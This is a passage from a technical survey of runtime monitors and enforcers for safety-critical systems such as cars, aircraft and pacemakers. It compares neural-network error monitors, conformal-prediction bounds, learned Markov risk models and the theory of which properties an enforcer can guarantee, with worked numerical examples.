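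Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help. They knew which pictures came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a monitor that flags exactly those. They did this for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new classes of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the pictures were blurred or brightened, or when they contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. In these cases it also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

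They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This seems right for a car, where strange lighting is harmless as long as the detector still reports the pedestrian. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related test that checks whether the network's internal representation of an image contains the features its output normally depends on. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even when those features are absent.

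### Activation patterns and boxes

Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, so each neuron is either on or off. Neurons near the output tend to respond to high-level features of the image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor on this basis:

1. After training, run the network on the training images again and keep those it classifies correctly.
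2. For each of these images, record which neurons in a chosen layer are on (1) and off (0), and store the pattern under the image's class.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
4. In operation, warn if the current pattern is not among those stored for the class that the network has predicted.

The monitor stores the patterns as binary decision diagrams, the compact graphs that DejaVu also uses. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in a large layer the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the output.

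On-off patterns don't show how strongly a neuron responds. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. These intervals form a box, and the monitor warns when the current values fall outside it. In the paper's example with two neurons, four training inputs of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Both neurons are on for all four inputs, so the on-off monitor stores only the pattern 11. The table shows how the two monitors, with γ = 0, would treat four invented inputs that the network assigns to this class.

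| Neuron values | Pattern | Pattern monitor | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.47) | 11 | accepts | accepts |
| (0.90, 0.90) | 11 | accepts | warns |
| (0.00, 0.48) | 01 | warns | warns |
| (0.31, 0.505) | 11 | accepts | accepts |

The values in the second row are far higher than any in training, but the pattern is the same. With γ = 1, the pattern monitor would accept the third row as well. The last row lies in an empty corner of the box, since no training input combined such a low first value with such a high second one. Henzinger and colleagues reduce these empty corners by sorting the training values of each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

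A warning from either monitor means that no correctly classified training image put these neurons into such a state. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. However, a warning shows only that the state is unfamiliar, and the network may still be right. The absence of a warning proves even less, because a misclassified image can also produce values inside the box.

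Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and is wrong on 1.19% of test images. The last column of the table follows from that error rate and the other two columns.

| γ | Share of images with a warning | Share of warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

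A higher γ makes each warning more likely to be justified, but the monitor misses more errors. On traffic signs, with only the stop sign monitored, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut warnings from 33% of images to 4.6% and increased the share of warnings that were justified from 10% to 55%.

Both methods leave out training images that the network misclassified. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving these out raised the share of errors a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

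*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a count of the values that fall outside their intervals, using the box with the lowest count. In the two-neuron example, (0.90, 0.90) would score 2 and (0.00, 0.48) would score 1. The paper also extends the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same neuron at every position in the image. Recording each position separately would make the monitor react whenever an object moves sideways, so the monitor instead records the share of positions at which the neuron is on, along with the neuron's lowest and highest values.

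### Distance and energy scores

Other monitors compute a single number for how unusual an input is. The simplest use the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ into values that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

A monitor can warn when the network's highest softmax probability is low, but networks often assign high probabilities to inputs unlike their training data. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95. Dividing the logits by 3 before applying softmax made the probabilities less extreme. A threshold of 0.6 then filtered out much of the clothing and still let the digits through.

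The energy score is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, log(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)). It preserves the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For the logits (10, 5) and (2, −3), softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.993 in both cases, but the energy scores are about 10 and 2. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, so a monitor can flag inputs with low energy scores. A threshold between 2 and 10 would flag only the input with logits (2, −3).

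Distance scores compare the neuron values *x* with those from training. The Mahalanobis distance *m* takes into account how neurons vary together:

*m*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where μ is the average of the training values for a class and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how closely it follows the others. Suppose two neurons have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on each neuron taken alone, and a box covering −2 to 2 on both would accept them both. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two neurons almost never move in opposite directions.

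The method works best if the training values form a roughly elliptical cloud, but in neural networks they often don't. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this assumption by storing the training values and measuring the distance to the closest ones, but the storage they need grows with the training set. Yahiaoui and colleagues treat boxes as a compromise between the two, since boxes are compact and enough of them can still follow an irregular shape.

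Researchers usually test these scores on how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Guérin and colleagues instead compared six monitors by the errors they caught, the ranking changed. The box monitor caught the most, an advantage the usual test did not reveal.

### Consistency checks

A monitor can also treat the network as a black box and look for contradictions in its outputs. PerceMon does this with rules about objects that vanish or jump between images. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that applies the same idea to a pair of cameras. For each object detected in one view, the system calculates where the object should appear in the other. If the detector finds nothing there, it has probably missed the object. Another system uses lidar to locate the edges of the road and compares them with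 the area that a neural network has labelled as road in the camera image.

A monitor can also check a network's output against knowledge about the world, for example that objects cannot move faster than physics allows and that cars do not appear in the sky. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that divides the image into regions and records which objects appear in each region of the training images, and at what sizes. It raises an alarm when a detection does not match any of these records. Rahman and colleagues also describe a robot that drives autonomously at a given place only if earlier visits suggest that its pedestrian detector will work there.

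Most of these checks need at least one correct detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every image from both cameras, its reports are consistent but wrong. A second type of sensor can reveal such a miss. In the car-park example, a lidar would have measured something 5.5 metres ahead when the detector reported nothing. But the monitor would then have to decide whether the lidar points come from a person or a bush, which is itself a perception problem, and the extra sensor costs money. Delay also matters, because a car moving at 3 m/s travels almost another metre while the monitor waits for three contradictory images at ten images per second.

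### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor for each of the three questions on their runway detector, a small version of the YOLO network. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The training-data monitor compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and number of edges with those of the training images. They used a box monitor on the network's last layer to catch wrong outputs. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images with one runway each, and the network was wrong on about a fifth of them.

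They report three numbers, each as a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
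| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Training data | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Each monitor catches only about a fifth of the errors, but they catch largely different ones, so together they catch almost half. Together they also reject 39% of the images that the network got right. The box monitor is the most selective, which makes sense because it is the only one of the three that takes the network's behaviour into account.

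The results were very different when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The training-data monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when the images are nearly unreadable, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors. In moderate fog, however, the network was still right on 74% of images, and the training-data monitor rejected four in five of those. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and leaving the finer decisions to the box monitor. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

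The box monitor also cannot detect when the network misses an object, because it checks only the neuron values that belong to each object the network reports. If the network reports no runway, there are no values to check. A simple rule could catch this error on a landing aircraft, where a runway is always in view and an empty output must therefore be wrong. Dario and colleagues did not include such a rule, and it would not work for a car, since a lane may well be empty.

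### Missed objects

Without a second sensor, a monitor has to estimate from the whole scene whether the detector is likely to have missed something, such as a pedestrian. Recent experiments have tried three sources of information for this: the driving conditions, the detector's internal values and a second neural network.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that describes the conditions in each camera image by weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. The monitor learns "fuzzy" rules, which assign an image by degree to groups of similar conditions and predict whether the detector is reliable in them. It formed ten groups from about 6,100 images of real traffic. The detector was unreliable in two of them, and the typical example of one was a very dark city street on a clear night. The method's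 main strength is that engineers can read the rules and exclude the unreliable conditions from the operational design domain.

The monitor performed poorly as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested it on roughly 2,300 new images within the reduced domain and compared it with other methods, including random warnings.

| Monitor | Safety gain, any missed object | Availability cost | Safety gain, dangerous misses | Availability cost |
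|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The dangerous misses were of stopped cars in the vehicle's path. Salvi and colleagues report a greater increase in safety than existing monitors provide, but their fuzzy monitor caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object and none of those with a dangerous miss. It reduces availability only slightly because it rarely warns. The researchers argue that little was left to gain within the reduced domain, and only about eleven images were dangerous, but roughly 40% of the test images contained some missed object. Weather and lighting seem to indicate where misses are more common, but they are of little help in telling whether a particular image contains one.

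*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors layers inside a detector that finds objects in lidar scans. It computes five statistics for each channel of those layers, including the mean and the maximum, and a small network examines these over four scans covering 1.5 seconds. The researchers trained the small network to recognise scans in which the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 contained a miss.

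Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a miss gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also shows how many scans without a miss trigger an alarm when the monitor is set to catch 95% of scans with a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 0.957 |
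| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| TRIM, one scan | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| TRIM, four scans | 0.704 | 0.759 |

Using several scans helps only slightly. At the 95% setting, the best version would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones on the test set. Even if it had to catch only half of the misses, the false-alarm rate would be 24%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as a standalone alarm. The small network is fast, taking 0.16 milliseconds, not counting the time to extract the statistics.

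The detector's confidence did worse than guessing at identifying scans with a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these scans tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that the detector assigns very high confidence to at least one.

The best results come from Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, who added a second network. Their monitor compares the internal values of a YOLO detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures. Two trained encoders turn these into lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between them:

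*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The researchers trained the encoders on about 58,000 everyday photographs so that *s* is high when the detector has found every person and low when it has missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, which puts *s* close to 0, so an input that neither network can process meaningfully should trigger a warning by default.

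With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the photographs. Three out-of-distribution methods that used only the detector's internal values reached 65.1% to 65.5%, barely better than no monitor. This is further evidence that unfamiliarity does not predict errors well on familiar kinds of image. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those methods did not learn from examples of missed people. A more comparable method, trained on the same labels but using only DINO, reached 69.1%.

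The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six new categories, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and a nearest-neighbour monitor reached 32.8%. In rain, snow and fog, the category most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that their monitor also achieves 85% in new visual domains. The time needed to run DINO alongside the detector could be a problem in a car, but they did not measure it.

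Both TRIM and the DINO monitor may work partly because they recognise crowded scenes. Each was trained on labels that mark a scene as unsafe if the detector has missed even one object, which is more likely when there are many. Neither study compared its monitor with one that only counts the detected objects. If crowding explains much of the result, these monitors would be less useful for catching a missed pedestrian in an otherwise empty car park.

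## Can a monitor predict a violation, and what is its probability worth?

A monitor can predict a violation by forecasting how the current run will continue and evaluating the property on the forecast. The car in the car park needs this early warning because it takes 3 metres to stop. A statistical method can attach a probability to the prediction. That probability describes how often such predictions hold over many runs in unchanged conditions, so it is a weaker guarantee about the current run than it may seem.

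### From a forecast to a lower bound

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, train a neural network on recorded runs to predict a system's future states from those observed so far. The monitor appends the forecast to the observed states and computes the combined trace's STL margin, which is its distance from a violation. For example, if a car must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian for the next two seconds and the closest it comes in the forecast is 2.1 metres, the forecast margin is 1.1 metres.

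Forecasts can be too optimistic, so the monitor needs to know by how much. Conformal prediction measures this on past runs:

1. Record *K* calibration runs, separate from those that trained the predictor, in the same conditions as later operation.
2. Cut each run off at the same moment, forecast the rest and compute the forecast margin ρ̂. Compute the true margin ρ from the full recording.
3. Note the overstatement *R* = ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
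4. Sort the overstatements. For a permitted error δ, let *C* be the *p*-th smallest, where *p* = ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.
5. In operation, subtract *C* from each new forecast margin.

With 99 runs and a permitted error of 5%, *p* is 95. If the 95th smallest overstatement is 0.8, subtracting it from the forecast margin of 1.1 gives a lower bound of 0.3, so the car should stay at least 1.3 metres away.

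The proof is short. The new run also has an overstatement, although nobody knows it yet. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its overstatement is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are sorted. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration value only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. Therefore

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − *C*) ≥ 1 − δ

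The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor produces large overstatements and a large deduction. A negative bound means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation at the chosen level, not that one is likely.

Lower permitted error rates require more runs, because *p* must not exceed *K*. A permitted error of 5% requires at least 19 runs, 0.1% requires at least 999, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

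Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and a target of 95%, and the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two neural lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs and two properties each. In those tests the bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, about the scatter expected from samples of this size.

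They also describe an indirect version that bounds the error of every predicted state and then takes the worst case. It shows which part of a formula is at risk and when, but it has to divide the permitted error probability among all the predicted steps. For the aircraft's 200 steps, that left 0.025% per step, so even with 5,680 runs the monitor had to allow for the largest error observed at each step.

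### What the 95% covers

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. An engineer has only one calibration set, so the bound may hold more or less often than average. With 99 calibration runs, nine calibration sets in ten will give a bound that holds for between 91% and 98% of new runs. More calibration runs narrow this range.

The 95% guarantee is also an average over easy and hard runs. Suppose a car makes 5% of its runs at dusk, when its forecasts are always far too optimistic, and the rest in daylight, when they are good. A monitor could be wrong in every run at dusk and still meet its 95% target, so a driver at dusk can't conclude that the current run has a 95% chance of being safe.

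The guarantee limits how often the bound fails among all runs, not among the runs that the monitor declares safe. If the bound fails in 50 of 1,000 runs and the monitor declares only 100 safe, up to half of those 100 could be unsafe.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Its monitors check properties of the recent past instead of forecasting, but they have to estimate distances and speeds from images, and the researchers calibrated the errors in the same way. On traffic recorded by Waymo, with a target of 90%, the bounds held more than 90% of the time for every property. However, one property was violated in only about 4% of time steps, and one of the monitors declared 31.9% of those steps safe. When violations are this rare, a monitor can meet the overall target while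 missing almost a third of them.

Finally, the basic guarantee covers only one prediction time. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated the aircraft monitor for predictions made 2.3 seconds into the run. A monitor in a car makes a new prediction several times a second, so it has many more chances to be wrong. Hoxha and colleagues measured the tradeoff of a stronger guarantee, under which the bound must hold at every moment of an 8.8-second recording. The table shows their results for keeping clear of traffic ahead over the previous 0.4 seconds. The direct monitor estimates the margin for the whole time window from the images, while the step-by-step monitor estimates the current values and combines them over time.

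| Monitor | Guarantee | Deduction | Steps declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | one random moment | 0.82 | 96.9% |
| Direct | whole recording | 6.36 | 64.1% |
| Step-by-step | one random moment | 1.64 | 91.0% |
| Step-by-step | whole recording | 4.27 | 75.4% |

The property held at essentially every step, so nearly all the refusals were unnecessary. Even the stronger guarantee is much too weak to cover a day of driving. Eight hours contain about 3,300 stretches of 8.8 seconds, and a 10% error rate would allow the bound to fail at some point in about 330 of them. Most of those failures would be harmless, because a bound can be wrong without the car being in danger, but we can't tell from the guarantee how many.

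### When operation differs from calibration

The proof requires the new run to be interchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose engineers calibrate the monitor in a dry car park and the floor then gets wet. The predictor still forecasts a 3-metre stop, so its forecasts become more overoptimistic. If every overstatement grows by 0.4, those that would have been between 0.4 and 0.8 on a dry floor now exceed the monitor's deduction of 0.8. If 15% of runs fall in that range, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. The monitor keeps subtracting 0.8 and does not report the change.

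A monitor can itself cause such a change. If the car brakes whenever the bound turns negative, its runs will differ from calibration runs without this braking, so engineers should calibrate with the enforcer switched on.

One repair is to assume a limit on how much conditions can change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, do this with several measures of change, of which total variation is the simplest. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in calibration and in operation. If the limit ε is 0.02, an event with a probability of 3% in calibration has at most 5% in operation. To keep the error in operation below 5%, the engineer therefore calibrates for 3%, and the rule becomes

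*p* = ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

The table continues the example with 99 runs and a forecast margin of 1.1. The deductions below the first row are invented.

| Assumed limit ε | Overstatement used | Deduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 97th smallest | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.05 or more | none | unlimited | none |

Once the assumed change is as large as the permitted error, extra calibration runs don't help, because the system could still fail too often in operation even if no calibration run fails.

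Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft altitudes, with random noise whose standard deviation was 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in operation. They wanted the bounds to hold 80% of the time and estimated the change between calibration and operation at 0.142. Under their formula, the deduction therefore becomes the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 overstatements instead of the 1,601st. The robust bound reached the 80% target, but the ordinary one did not. Indirect bounds, which are more cautious, reached it even without the correction.

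Their second experiment shows how little change the method can tolerate. A simulated robot arm picked up a box and had to move it slowly near a human inspector. Between calibration and operation, the researchers moved the box's range of starting positions by 1 centimetre in each of two directions, and they estimated the resulting change in the overstatements at 0.051. The method could still give a finite bound because they permitted an error of 20%, but it could not have done so if they had permitted only 5%.

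It is also unclear how to set the limit. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot from 800 runs in each set of conditions, but an engineer who has 800 runs from operation could calibrate on those directly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that the limit is often unknown in advance and treat it as a setting for making the monitor more cautious. That is sensible, but the resulting 95% is then only as reliable as the guessed limit.

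Another repair is to give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble operation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, weight each run *x* by the likelihood ratio

*w*(*x*) = *p*_operation(*x*) / *p*_calibration(*x*)

Suppose 20 of 100 calibration runs took place on a wet floor, but half of all runs in operation will. Each wet run then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each dry run 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The monitor adds up the weights of the runs, starting from the smallest overstatement, and deducts the overstatement at which the sum reaches 95% of the total weight. If the largest overstatements all come from wet runs, the monitor deducts the third largest instead of the fifth largest, which it would deduct under the ordinary rule. The exact guarantee also requires adding the new run's weight to the total, which Wang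 and colleagues' formula leaves out. With that weight included, the monitor deducts the second largest.

Uneven weights also make the result less stable. The effective sample size is

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*² = 100² / 156.25 = 64

so the 100 runs are worth about 64 equally weighted ones.

The guarantee holds for the true ratios, but Wang and colleagues have to estimate theirs from the density of the recorded runs. Weighting can't help with conditions that never occurred in calibration, since there are no runs to weight. It also assumes that runs that have the same monitor inputs turn out the same way, which fails if the floor is wet and the monitor can't detect it.

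Wang and colleagues used the method to classify complete traces, such as normal or anomalous ship behaviour, rather than to forecast. Weighted and ordinary calibration gave almost the same results on both datasets. The team suggests that retraining the classifier with some operational data had already removed most of the mismatch. Weighting therefore added almost no extra caution, but the experiment doesn't show that it would make a monitor reliable again after a serious change.

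### Computing the risk from a learned model

A monitor can instead compute the probability of a violation from a model of the system. A Markov model consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. In a hidden Markov model, the monitor receives noisy observations rather than the states themselves. For a landing aircraft, the state might include the true position of a vehicle near the runway, and the observation might be the position estimated from a camera image.

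After each observation, the monitor updates the probability of every state *s*. It then combines these with *r*(*s*), the probability of a violation within a set number of steps from that state:

risk = Σ P(*s* | observations so far) · *r*(*s*)

If there is an 80% chance that the vehicle is parked, where the risk is 0.05, and a 20% chance that it is moving onto the runway, where the risk is 0.6, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. Unlike the conformal figure, this probability applies to the current run, given what the monitor has observed, but it is correct only if the model is correct. Probabilistic shields use similar calculations to decide which actions to block.

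Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the model from simulated runs and represent each transition probability by an interval. An interval starts almost as wide as possible and narrows with experience. If the system visits a state *N* times and takes a certain transition *k* times, each end *b* of the interval becomes

(*n* · *b* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

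where *n* is the weight of the earlier interval. With a starting interval of 0.01 to 0.99 and *n* = 10, a transition that occurs in 9 of 90 visits gets the interval 0.091 to 0.189. One that occurs in 1 of 10 visits has the same frequency but gets 0.055 to 0.545. If new data contradict the interval, the method uses a smaller *n* so that the interval adjusts faster.

The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows, so it is cautious about situations that were rare in training. The training procedure also runs more simulations from observation sequences with a wide range of possible risks. The extra simulations helped considerably in a test with two robots but hardly at all in one with a landing aircraft.

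Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with an ideal one that knew the true model. In a test where one robot had to avoid another, an ordinary hidden Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, though usually only slightly. Their monitor, which uses probability intervals, almost always overestimated it. On the small and medium-sized problems, their monitor missed no more dangerous sequences than the ideal one at any alarm threshold, except in a version of snakes and ladders that hid some of the state information from the learner. Its false alarms stayed close to the ideal monitor's level.

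It also did much better than a conformal monitor, but that monitor was an older design for systems without random behaviour, so the result isn't evidence against Lindemann and colleagues' method. One risk estimate took 20 milliseconds on a model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the conformal monitor, and both are fast enough for a car.

The intervals are weaker than ordinary statistical error bounds because they have no stated probability of containing the true value. In the example above, the true probability could be 0.2, just outside the interval of 0.091 to 0.189, and the monitor might then underestimate the risk. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, but do not bound the error after any given number of runs. The proof also assumes that the engineer has chosen the right states and that the probabilities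 stay the same, so the result may not hold on a wet floor either.

The size of the model is the more immediate obstacle. On a more detailed landing problem with 10,760 states, every learned monitor's risk estimates were far from the ideal ones, possibly because violations were rare in the training runs. On a version with 21,520 states, the computation did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

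## Which properties can an enforcer guarantee?

An enforcer can guarantee a property if it always has an action available that prevents the next violation. An enforcer that can only halt a program can guarantee only safety properties. One that can also hold back or add actions can guarantee more properties, but fewer of these in a moving car, because the car keeps moving while the enforcer waits.

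### Halting a run or editing it

The theory dates from 2000, when Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analysed enforcers that follow a program's steps and halt it just before a forbidden one. A *security automaton* specifies which steps are permitted in each state. In one example, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", which permits every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which has no transition for sending, so the enforcer halts the program if it tries to send.

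Such an enforcer has no information about the future. It must stop a run as soon as the run violates the policy, even if later steps would correct the violation, because the program might stop before taking them. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties can be enforced under these two conditions. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver. The automaton can block every other step, but it can't make the seller deliver.

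An enforcer often does not need to halt the whole program. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, consider a server that must answer each request before it accepts the next. An enforcer can suppress a premature request and let the server continue. They prove that suppression alone can enforce every formula in the safety part of their logic, and they give a procedure that generates the enforcer from the formula.

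Enforcers can do more if they can insert actions as well as suppress them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model such enforcers as *edit automata* in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. An edit automaton can hold back each action while the program continues as if the action had happened, then release the stored actions once the sequence is acceptable. Other researchers have built enforcers that store actions in this way, including some that only delay events to meet timing rules. If a rule requires five seconds between two file requests and they arrive at seconds 1 and 4, a delaying enforcer holds the later request until second 6.

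Ligatti and his co-authors show that edit automata can enforce every *renewal property* for which the empty run is acceptable and a program can check whether a finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some non-safety properties, such as a policy that every nonempty run must eventually include an audit. A run without an audit so far violates this policy but can still be repaired, so the enforcer stores its actions until the audit occurs.

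The rule "close every file you open" is not a renewal property if there are several files. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file eventually, but some file is always open, so the enforcer could never release the stored actions.

### Soundness and transparency

Two standard demands define correct enforcement. If *E*(σ) is the enforcer's output for the run σ, and φ is the property, they are

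- **soundness**: *E*(σ) satisfies φ for every σ,
- **transparency**: if σ already satisfies φ, then *E*(σ) = σ.

Ligatti and colleagues also consider a looser form of transparency, in which the output only has to be equivalent to the input. Preventing bad behaviour and preserving good behaviour are each trivial alone. An enforcer that keeps a car parked prevents it from hitting anything, and one that does nothing leaves all good behaviour unaltered.

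Even together, they don't determine how to correct a bad run. Gentle braking and an emergency stop may both keep a car clear of a pedestrian. Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore add a third demand, minimal modification. Among all signals *o* that satisfy an STL formula, their enforcer must choose one that minimises the largest deviation from the original signal *x*:

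max over *t* of |*x*(*t*) − *o*(*t*)|

For instance, if the formula limits commanded acceleration to 2 m/s², the enforcer changes a command of 3 m/s² to 2 m/s². This measure counts only the largest change, so it would permit equally large changes when the command already met the limit. It also depends on the enforcer being able to rewrite the signal, which is possible for a command but not for the distance to a pedestrian.

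### Time cannot be paused

Schneider noticed that some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program. Suppose no user may wait longer than 60 seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation shows in a finite part of the trace, but halting the program can't prevent a violation because time keeps passing. If the limit were 60 program steps instead, halting would work, because a halted program takes no more steps.

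Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this into a general condition by separating actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

An enforcer can guarantee the login rule by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't guarantee the delivery rule by halting the system, because the violation happens when the clock ticks, and the enforcer can't stop the clock. In general, an enforcer can guarantee a property only if every violating trace contains a point at which the violation becomes irreparable, and the enforcer can prevent the action at that point. The enforcer must also be able to compute, at each step, whether the next action is acceptable.

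Some deadlines become enforceable again if the enforcer can insert actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) places an enforcer between a pacemaker and the heart. One rule requires the ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, to beat within a set time of its last beat. If the pacemaker sends no pulse, the enforcer can send one. Another rule sets a minimum time between beats, and the two rules are compatible only if that minimum is shorter than the deadline. The enforcer can also edit the signals that the pacemaker receives from the heart, but this doesn't undo a heartbeat.

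Buffering is much less useful in such systems. Pinisetty et al. require the enforcer to respond within the same control cycle, because a delayed pulse would reach the heart too late. Ligatti et al. had already acknowledged a related limit in software, where an enforcer can't hold back an email and also let the program react to the reply, and where delaying a time-dependent action may change its effect. In the car park example, the car travels another 3 metres if the enforcer holds back a brake command for one second.

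To keep the moving car at least 1 metre from a pedestrian, an engineer has to write a rule about the car's commands, because the enforcer can reject a command to keep rolling but can't directly prevent the gap from shrinking. The car travels 0.3 metres in the tenth of a second between decisions, which must be added to the 4-metre braking limit, so the enforceable rule is "brake unless the gap is at least 4.3 metres".

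This assumes a pedestrian who stands still. If the pedestrian may walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s, the limit rises to 6.7 metres, because waiting and stopping take 1.6 seconds. If someone may step out from behind a pillar 2 metres ahead, the car has to drive more slowly from the start. The guarantee always depends on a bound on what the environment can do.

### The cruise-control enforcer

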